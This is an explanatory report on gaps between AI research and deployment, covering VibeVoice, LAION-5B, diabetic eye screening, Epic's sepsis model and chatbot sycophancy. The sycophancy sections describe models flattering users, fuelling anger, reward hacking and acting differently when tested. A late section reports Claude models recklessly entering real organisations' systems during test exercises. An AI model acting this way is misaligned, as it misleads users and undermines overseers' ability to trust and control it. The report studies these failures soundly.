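When developers discuss ethics, they seldom describe a remedy. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) started with 2,346 model documents and used keywords to select 265 for close reading. The ethical discussion in these mostly named problems and restricted uses. Suggestions for reducing risk were scarce and mostly too vague to act on. Happe and Cito found a similar gap in papers on attack software.

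Some developers doubt that stricter rules would help. In 2022 Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project about the ethics of their work. According to a summary in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), the community knew about the problems, but strict rules could lead people to copy the project and continue elsewhere, where it would be harder to govern. This suggests that contributors could hope to influence people within their community but had little influence over anyone who took the code and left.

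### VibeVoice and its copies

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that generates long spoken conversations, such as podcasts, from text. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) warned that people could use it for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and advised against real-world use "without further testing and development". According to a copy of the model card, *VibeVoice 1.5B*, the software also inserted a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark into every recording.

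On 5 September, 11 days after the release, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. The notice does not describe those uses. In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in a copy of the repository, Microsoft said it had disabled the project until it was confident "that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No company can guarantee that for code it has already published, and the later version omits the condition.

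Users had begun making backups before the notice appeared. A converted version of the larger model, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, could still be downloaded in August 2026. By then, the pages of 85 models on Hugging Face cited the *VibeVoice Technical Report*. At least one of these is a later Microsoft model, and the count doesn't show how many of the others contain the withdrawn model.

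In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model with a set of voices supplied in an encoded form, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Microsoft asked users who wanted another voice to contact the team, a step that a research-only label does not add. But anyone who wants to avoid this step can look for a copy of the old model.

### The argument over open release

Schuhmann and colleagues argue for openness partly on safety grounds. At the time, companies had trained their leading image models on private datasets, so outsiders could not look for the causes of harmful behaviour. Outside researchers had examined LAION's earlier, smaller dataset of 400 million pairs and reported problems. In response, LAION improved the labels for inappropriate images in LAION-5B.

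The Stanford finding supports this argument, even though it embarrassed LAION. Thiel could examine the dataset because it was public. A company that collects images from the same web may have the same illegal material in a private dataset, where no outsider can find it. But openness did not ensure that anyone checked the data before it was in wide use. Thiel's check came almost 21 months after the dataset's release and 16 months after the public release of Stable Diffusion.

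Schuhmann and colleagues also want to give researchers outside a few large companies the chance to study such models. How much those researchers benefit depends on their computing resources. Training the largest model on the 400-million-pair dataset took 35,200 processor hours (400 specialised processors for 88 hours), and CompVis gives 150,000 hours for Stable Diffusion. A small university group could not repeat that, but it could search the data for problems or run experiments on the finished model. Releasing a trained model may matter more to such a group than releasing the data.

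Thiel argued that a dataset taken from the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation. PetaPixel quotes Thiel as saying it should not have been "open-sourced without a lot more rigorous attention". ETCentric reported similar concerns about Stable Diffusion, which at first lacked filters against fake images of public figures. The strongest argument for this view is that a public release is irreversible, so developers must find serious problems beforehand or accept that some copies will keep them.

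The two sides disagree less about access for researchers than about access for everyone else. For outside scrutiny, independent people need to be able to inspect a model and its data, but they don't need a licence for commercial products. Stable Diffusion's research-only stage offered that kind of access, but it lasted about two weeks at most, which was too short for an audit like Thiel's. A longer stage would also have had drawbacks. Somebody would have had to judge the applications, people without a university post might have been turned away, and one leaked copy could have defeated the purpose of restricting access.

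LAION adopted a version of this compromise for Re-LAION-5B. Users must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research before they can download it. They could still lie or share their copies, but LAION has a record of who asked. In 2023, without such a record for the original LAION-5B, it had to post a notice on its website and hope that people who held the dataset would read it.

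## Diabetic eye screening: a case where the missing steps were carried out

Stable Diffusion went from a release for researchers to a public one in about two weeks. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease took much longer to reach patients. A small team began work on it in 2015 and published results on its accuracy in 2016, but Google didn't license it to other companies until 2024. In between, Google and its partners did much of the work that the first paper had left out.

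Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. In screening programmes, nurses or technicians photograph the back of the eye and a trained person examines the picture. The software examines the picture in that person's place.

### What the 2016 paper measured

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs from the US and India. A panel of 54 eye doctors, some of them in their last year of training, had graded each photograph three to seven times. The team tested the network on 9,963 new photographs from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals, taking the majority decision of seven or eight specialists as the correct answer.

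The network had to find "referable" disease, which is serious enough to need closer follow-up than a yearly check. At the setting meant for screening, it flagged 97.5% of the American photographs that showed referable disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 93.4% of those that did not (its specificity). The French results were similar. About 78 in every 1,000 readable American photographs showed referable disease, so the network would catch 76 of these, miss two, and wrongly flag about 61 others.

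Gulshan and colleagues concluded that "further research is necessary" to find out whether clinics could use the software and whether it would improve care. They also called for a test against a standard that did not depend on experts who had helped to develop the algorithm. They warned that the software could miss other eye diseases, so it could not replace a full examination. They did not name anyone to do the further work, which was also true of most of the future-work statements that Suray and colleagues studied. But Google had sponsored the study, and seven authors reported a pending patent, so the company had a commercial reason to continue.

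The headline figures apply only to photographs that the specialists could read. The specialists judged 1,158 of the American photographs (11.6%) not fully gradable, and the team left these out of the main test. In a second analysis, the network also had to flag unreadable photographs, and it flagged 16% of the readable photographs without referable disease, up from 6.6%. The second analysis is closer to real use because a clinic has to deal with every photograph its nurses take, but its results do not appear in the abstract.

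### What happened in Thai clinics

Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

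In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how the software fitted into this work at 11 clinics. The researchers, mostly from Google, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about it. The test lasted eight months, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

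The software rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand, so the problem was probably far worse in some places than in others. Nurses often worked quickly and in poor light. Google had designed the software to reject doubtful images because it might miss disease in a blurred picture.

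However, each rejection created work for patients or nurses. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected picture, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because a referral could cause them unnecessary hardship.

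The internet connection caused another delay. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, or two to three minutes per patient with one photograph per eye. A clinic that uploaded images one at a time could therefore screen at most 20 to 30 people an hour. One nurse said that the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

The software also helped nurses. One had screened 1,000 patients alone, and Beede told MIT Technology Review that with the tool "she's unstoppable". Other nurses expected to learn from its results. Beede and colleagues found that most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but didn't know how to judge the severity. Several complained that doctors dismissed their assessments and hoped the software would back them up.

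Google could have predicted some of these problems from its data. Graders had assessed the quality of some training images and found about a quarter not fully gradable, close to the share later rejected in the Thai clinics. A test set could also include more dim or blurred photographs. But photographs could not have shown that uploads were slow or that patients had no way to reach the specialist. A nurse's advice to stay away is even harder to detect, because a patient who follows it never enters the accuracy figures.

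Image quality also depends on who takes the picture. MDedge describes a comparison in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while a trained photographer took them in the specialty clinics. A company that tested its software only on specialty-clinic images could badly underestimate how many patients the software would send away.

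After the fieldwork, Google held design workshops with nurses, camera operators and specialists at future sites. The options included letting nurses use their judgement in borderline cases and changing the model to handle imperfect images better. These options were meant to fix the whole clinic's routine, and the nurses who knew that routine had not co-written the 2016 paper.

### Testing the software on new patients

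While Beede's team was talking to nurses, another group was measuring the software's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a prospective study, which enrolled new patients instead of reusing stored photographs. The study ran at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020, and the analysis covered 7,651 patients. The software gave its result and referral advice during the visit.

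As a safety measure, regional retina specialists also read every image. The researchers compared both sets of readings with the judgement of a separate panel of specialists:

| For disease that threatens sight | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 91.4% (87.1 to 95.0) | 84.8% (79.4 to 90.0) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 95.4% (94.1 to 96.7) | 95.5% (94.1 to 96.7) |

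So the software missed fewer serious cases than the specialists and raised false alarms at about the same rate. Its sensitivity was lower than in 2016, but the two studies tested for different degrees of disease, so the difference does not measure how much accuracy the software lost in transfer.

The sites referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for eye disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. If Thailand reached its 60% target and referred patients at the same rate, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year. That is more than 4,000 for each of the 200 retinal specialists, although other eye doctors could see many of these patients.

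In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) raised a similar concern that patients might be unable to get specialist care after a correct referral. They called several supposed advantages "implied but unproven", including the idea that patients who get their results on the spot are more likely to attend a follow-up appointment. The study could not test this because it had no comparison group screened in the old way. There was also no validated solution yet for slow internet connections or for operator and camera problems.

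A trial in Tanzania has since tested the point about attendance. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that 2,378 people at 24 hospitals received either AI-supported or standard screening. Among those who needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. This supports one of the claimed benefits, though the trial may have used a different system from Google's. Almost two thirds of the people in the AI group who needed a referral still did not attend in time, and more accurate software would not have helped them.

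### Cost, scale and who did the work

*Cost-utility analysis of deep learning and trained human graders* (2023), by Srisubat, Kittrongsiri and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the prospective study, estimated what the change would cost Thailand. It used a computer model of patients' lifetime costs and health, with health measured in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. The model estimated that, compared with trained human graders, the software would save about US$2.70 per patient and add 0.0043 QALYs, or roughly a day and a half in full health.

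Health economists combine the two into a net monetary benefit:

$$\text{NMB} = \lambda \, \Delta Q - \Delta C$$

Here $\Delta Q$ is the gain in QALYs, $\Delta C$ is the change in cost, and $\lambda$ is what the health system is willing to pay for one QALY. With a Thai threshold of about US$5,000, the gain in health is worth about $21.50, and adding the saving brings the total benefit to roughly $24 per patient. In the model, the software remained good value when its price rose from $1 to $4 per patient. Most of the $24 comes from the very small gain in health, so it depends heavily on assumptions about who goes on to get treatment.

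In October 2024 Google licensed the software to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* says these companies will seek local regulatory approval and aim for 6 million free screenings over ten years. *Artificial Intelligence Could Boost Eye Care in Low-Income Countries* (Worth, 2025) describes the free screenings as a condition of the licence, which is a stronger commitment than an aim.

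Thailand's share is about 1 million screenings, according to *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Wang, 2025). About 6 million people in Thailand have diabetes, so 100,000 free screenings a year would reach fewer than 2% of them. Public hospitals could add more screenings, since Google expects Perceptra to work with the health ministry's Department of Medical Services.

*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports a total of more than 1 million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. The total was about 600,000 when Google announced the licences, so the pace since then has been roughly 280,000 a year. The partners would need to average 600,000 a year to meet the ten-year target. These are Google's own figures, and they don't measure how many people kept their sight.

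Google and Aravind Eye Hospital in India have also checked the software's accuracy after deployment. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, had photographs from 4,537 patients regraded, about 1% of the total. For severe or worse disease, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients would still be referred. Brant and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for all such algorithms. It can detect a decline in accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether patients were turned away or left untreated.

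The whole sequence looks like this:

| Step | When | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tests on stored photographs | 2015 to 2016 | Google, with images from Indian hospitals and American screening sites |
| CE mark, which allows sale in Europe | 2018 | Verily, Google's sister company at the time |
| Observation of nurses in Thai clinics | Published in 2020 | Google, with a retina specialist from Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok |
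| Prospective study in Thailand | 2018 to 2020 | Rajavithi Hospital, Google and other partners |
| Cost model | Published in 2023 | Researchers from the Thai programme and Google |
| Licensing and local approvals | From October 2024 | Google and the three companies |
| Accuracy check after deployment | Published in 2025 | Google, Verily and Aravind Eye Hospital |

Google paid for the 2016 study, including its partners' work extracting images, and shared the cost of the prospective study with Rajavithi Hospital. The prospective results were published more than five years after the first paper, and the licences came almost eight years after it. Few university groups could support a project for that long. Google also needed partners with patients, and the Thai ministry already had a national programme where the software could be tested.

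The ministry has tested more than accuracy. Thailand's Department of Medical Services' *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* compares AI with human screening, though it is unclear whose AI the trial used. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2022), lists the main outcomes as attendance after referral, the system's downtime and failure rate, and its cost. Apart from cost, these outcomes measure the problems Beede and colleagues had found by watching nurses at work.

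### What medicine has that most machine learning lacks

In the US and Europe, software that diagnoses disease generally counts as a medical device. Before selling it, a company has to satisfy device rules, which include specifying the intended use and providing evidence for that use. A research-only notice like openpilot's would not exempt a product sold to clinics for diagnosis. Manufacturers also have to report serious injuries linked to their devices, so regulators do not depend entirely on outsiders to find out about harm.

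Approval can take years and differs between countries. Google had the CE mark when it tested its software in Thailand, but it was still waiting for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2020. Another company, IDx, received the first FDA authorisation for an AI system of this kind in 2018, after a prospective trial with 900 primary care patients. Its system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Those figures are lower than Google's from 2016, but IDx measured them in primary care, where doctors would use the product.

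Medicine also has a customary order of studies, in which developers start with stored data, then try a system with a few clinicians under supervision, and run a larger trial if the early results are good. Researchers often register a trial publicly before it starts, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear. A robotics group that abandons a test with people after three near misses leaves no such public record.

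Different reporting standards cover different stages. DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, applies to the first small studies with real clinicians and patients. An author following it would have to report how people used the system, what errors and malfunctions occurred, and how the system fitted into existing work, which includes much of what Beede and colleagues found. TRIPOD+AI, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, including items on the source of the data, the handling of missing values and fairness.

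These standards share a weakness with the NeurIPS checklist. They govern what authors write about a study, but they cannot make anyone run one. DECIDE-AI requires more than the checklist, however, because authors must report what went wrong in use as well as discuss what might go wrong.

### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted first

Medical software can also spread before anyone outside the company that made it has tested it properly. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in 2021.

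They applied the model to the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, covering 38,455 stays. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve, which measures how well its scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

At the alert level the hospital used, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat with antibiotics in time, only 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

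This was one hospital, and the model may have worked better elsewhere. But any large hospital with the records could have run such a test before switching on the alerts. It would have learned how many useless alerts to expect, without a new trial or years of fieldwork.

KFF Health News reports that a law Congress passed in 2016, with support from the technology industry, exempts many kinds of medical software from federal review, including electronic health records and some tools that help doctors make decisions. A hospital that buys such a tool may assume somebody has checked it, because regulators have reviewed so much else that the hospital uses.

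Even authorisation does not guarantee published evidence. In *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) looked for clinical validation of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA. They found no published validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 of the 521 had been through a randomised trial. Companies may have given the FDA data they never published, so some of the 226 devices may have been tested, but doctors and patients could not examine the results. The FDA's list has since grown to more than 1,000 devices, so the share may have changed.

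The rules also focus on accuracy. MIT Technology Review pointed out in 2020 that neither FDA clearance nor the CE mark explicitly required an AI tool to improve patients' outcomes. Google's software could have met an accuracy requirement while sending a fifth of patients on unnecessary trips.

Independent comparisons could fill some of the gap, but they may depend on companies' willingness to take part. A team working with Britain's National Health Service tested approved eye screening algorithms on about 1.2 million images from more than 200,000 screening visits. According to BioVoice News' *Remidio's AI for diabetic retinopathy shows strong, balanced performance*, only eight of the 32 algorithms the team considered were in the final analysis. Some companies may have had good reasons not to take part, such as incompatible image formats, but a clinic that wanted to buy one of the other 24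 algorithms would learn nothing about it from this comparison, the largest real-world one so far.

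## Flattery in chatbots: a risk known from research and missing from release checks

The hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model could have tested it on their own records before they switched on the alerts. OpenAI could likewise have tested its April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Researchers had been publishing evidence of sycophancy, and ways to test for it, since 2022, but none of OpenAI's release checks measured it. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

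### Training a model on what people prefer

After training a language model on large amounts of text, companies usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), owes much to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, now usually called a reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted those choices. The researchers then trained the robot's policy to earn high scores, and sent new clips to the contractors as it improved.

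For a chatbot, people compare two written answers to the same question. The reward model gives answer A a score $r_A$ and answer B a score $r_B$, so that the probability of somebody preferring A is

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If people choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, A's score ends up about 0.4 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether they choose A because it is correct or because it is pleasant to read.

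Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, because the reward model scored the rest. But the policy learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly, including things that merely look good to the people who made the comparisons.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the same research, gives the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

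Many chatbot users ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they often can't judge the reply any better than those evaluators could judge depth. It is also harder to give them an aid like the white lines. Even users who could check an answer may rate it higher if it praises their business plan.

### Warnings from 2022 and 2023

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an early demonstration of sycophancy, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy. The models tended to choose answers that matched that view. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that this study and later ones found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size and often increases after training on human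 preferences.

It was still unclear whether the problem affected commercial chatbots in ordinary conversation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, made by their own company, Anthropic. The assistants gave more positive feedback on the same poem or argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

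Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's preference datasets for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive an answer was. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. However, each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

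In a test with 266 common misconceptions, the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer higher than a plain truthful one 95% of the time. This was a stress test, because the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts to make it as convincing as possible, while the truthful one corrected the user without any explanation. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

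Sharma and colleagues published their code and test data, so from October 2023 any company could ask its own model the same questions with and without a stated opinion. It could then count how often the answer changed, regardless of whether anybody liked the answers.

### How a slight preference can grow

Sharma and colleagues found that training against Anthropic's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They left the interaction between the reward model and the training method to future work. Shapira and colleagues, none of whom wrote the earlier paper, took up this question. This fits Boriceanu and colleagues' finding that follow-ups usually come from other people.

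They analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which training makes each possible answer more likely by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share $p$ of its answers before this training, and that agreeing answers all score $\Delta r$ higher than correcting ones. Their result then simplifies to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\beta\, \Delta r}$$

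where $p'$ is the share after training and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training pushes for a high score. Take the gap of about 0.4 from above, which corresponds to people preferring the agreeing answer 60% of the time. A model that agreed in 30% of cases would agree in 39% with $\beta = 1$, in 76% with $\beta = 5$ and in 96% with $\beta = 10$. So people with only a mild taste for agreement could end up with a chatbot that almost always agrees.

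The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before the training. With $\beta = 5$, a model that agreed in only 1% of cases would agree in about 7% afterward. Shapira and colleagues point out that there is little to amplify if a model is already confident in the correct answer whatever the user believes. They also propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before the training.

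The explanation from human feedback depends on people preferring agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues found reward gaps favouring such agreement for a substantial fraction of the prompts in their experiments. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found a weaker pattern. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Rewarding a chatbot for agreeing that the Earth is round, for example, does not teach it to flatter. The explanation therefore probably holds for some subjects and ways of collecting judgements, but not for all preference data.

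### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

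OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is much more specific. It also describes more serious behaviour than flattery, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

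According to the second account, the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and published no measurements that would let outsiders separate the effects of the changes.

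OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Whether replies seemed helpful and appropriate | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious users, also suicide and health | No results given |
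| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. The expert testers worried more about the model's tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

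The testers were uneasy about the update but the results from users were favourable, and the managers released it. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings will produce more flattery, and a trial that counts ratings will then show an improvement. The robotics researchers would have had the same problem if they had checked the robot's grasp by asking more people to watch through the same camera.

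A version of the 2023 tests might have detected the change, but those tests cover agreement on facts and feedback on people's work, whereas some of the worst replies in April encouraged anger or rash decisions. Every assistant that Sharma and colleagues tested was sycophantic to some degree, so OpenAI would also have needed to compare the update with the previous version and decide how large an increase was unacceptable.

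After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. Some future updates would first go to volunteers. Because OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance, it also promised to announce even subtle changes and list known limitations, so that users could connect a change in ChatGPT's advice with a change in the model.

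OpenAI was unusually open about its mistake, but both accounts come from the company itself. They do not include the test results, the number of people who received harmful advice, or an estimate of how much more sycophantic the model had become.

### How much published research concerns deployment

Just before this episode, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) measured how much published research dealt with problems of this kind. It drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities.

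The team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the collection. They then used a language model to filter out papers that weren't about safety or reliability, leaving 1,178, and to sort each of these into one of eight categories, such as testing, privacy, or alignment (making models behave as people intend). Corporate research was increasingly concentrated in alignment and testing, mostly of models not yet in use.

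Strauss and colleagues also searched for keywords on high-stakes topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found them in 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 safety papers, and many of the matching papers were not about safety at all. The counts give each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors:

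| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| On any high-stakes topic | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |
| On sycophancy, persuasion, addiction or reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Reward hacking, in the last row, means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted, as the robot hand did. Elsewhere the study gives smaller totals for all papers, which would raise the shares to about 5% and 7%. The shares are low with either set of totals, but the keywords identify relevant papers only roughly. A paper about advice to patients could be missed if its abstract doesn't mention hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, and one that only tests a model on financial data would be counted because it contains the word "financial".

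The study cannot include work that companies never publish, so it would miss, for example, OpenAI's internal research on emotional reliance unless that led to a paper. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, in which companies describe a model and its safety tests at release, so their percentages do not measure how much testing companies do. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to withhold unfavourable findings, and they want outside researchers to have access to records of how people use deployed systems.

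Such access could show how often chatbots flatter people and what happens afterwards. It would probably not have prevented the April release, since OpenAI already had data from its user trial and misread it. Researchers had also published on sycophancy, and the three papers that Strauss and colleagues highlight, including the two from 2022 and 2023, came largely from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But nobody at OpenAI had the job of turning those papers into a test that an update had to pass.

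### Release tests in 2026

By 2026, at least some companies were testing for sycophancy before release. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was markedly lower than in the previous Sonnet model, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Measuring both makes sense because a company that penalised only agreement could produce a chatbot that contradicts people who are right.

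OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI built the tests partly from difficult real conversations, and the new model did better on them than its predecessor. In 2025, emotional reliance was among the research topics OpenAI had not yet brought into its release process. The company has also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally.

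A published test result does not mean that a bad result would stop a release. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour, but it still deployed the model. A small regression may be acceptable if other safeguards are strong, but readers can't tell from the score alone how bad it would have had to be to prevent deployment.

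Models may also behave differently in tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. Still, if a chatbot flattered less when a conversation looked like a test, its sycophancy score would understate how much it flatters real users.

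### When a test reached real systems

Developers also assume that tests stay separate from the outside world, an assumption that failed in 2026 during cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the Claude models connected, and they gained access to real organisations' systems. These organisations had not agreed to take part, so the test had become a deployment without anyone deciding to release anything. Anthropic found three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a fourth in August among records that its first search had missed. It initially considered them closer to operational failures, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had also disregarded or misread evidence that the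 systems were real and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of behaviour this severe. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises from the internet as intended would have prevented all four incidents.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The assessment describes a release decision similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic concluded that its customers would probably prefer it too, and released it.

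Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. After the incidents, it built a test for the biased reasoning it had found in them, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8. As with GPT-4o, the general checks had looked acceptable, but nobody had measured this particular fault before release.

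## What the cases share, where they differ, and how sociologists explain it

Authors set some work aside in all ten cases. The cases differ in whether and where the authors said so, and in who, if anyone, took up the work.

| Case | What authors set aside | Where they said so | Who took it up | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statements | Effects on society | A compulsory section, later an optional one | A few authors | Ethics reviewers, in some cases |
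| Checklists and stock sentences | Misuse and safeguards | A form, or ICML's ready-made text | A minority of authors | Unknown |
| Future work in language processing | Repairs, extensions, applications | Conclusions and future-work sections | Mostly other researchers, for up to half of the proposals | Unknown, but in a related field seldom the proposal |
| Robot learning | Safe stopping, work near people | Limitations sections, or nowhere | Integrators, laboratory staff | A real workplace and its safety standards |
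| openpilot | Fitness for public roads | The README | Comma in part, then the US regulator | A product to sell, then five crashes |
| ArduPilot | Use in weapons | A code of conduct | Armed forces, arms companies | War and contracts |
| Computer vision | Use on people | Often nowhere | Outside researchers traced the uses | Concern about surveillance |
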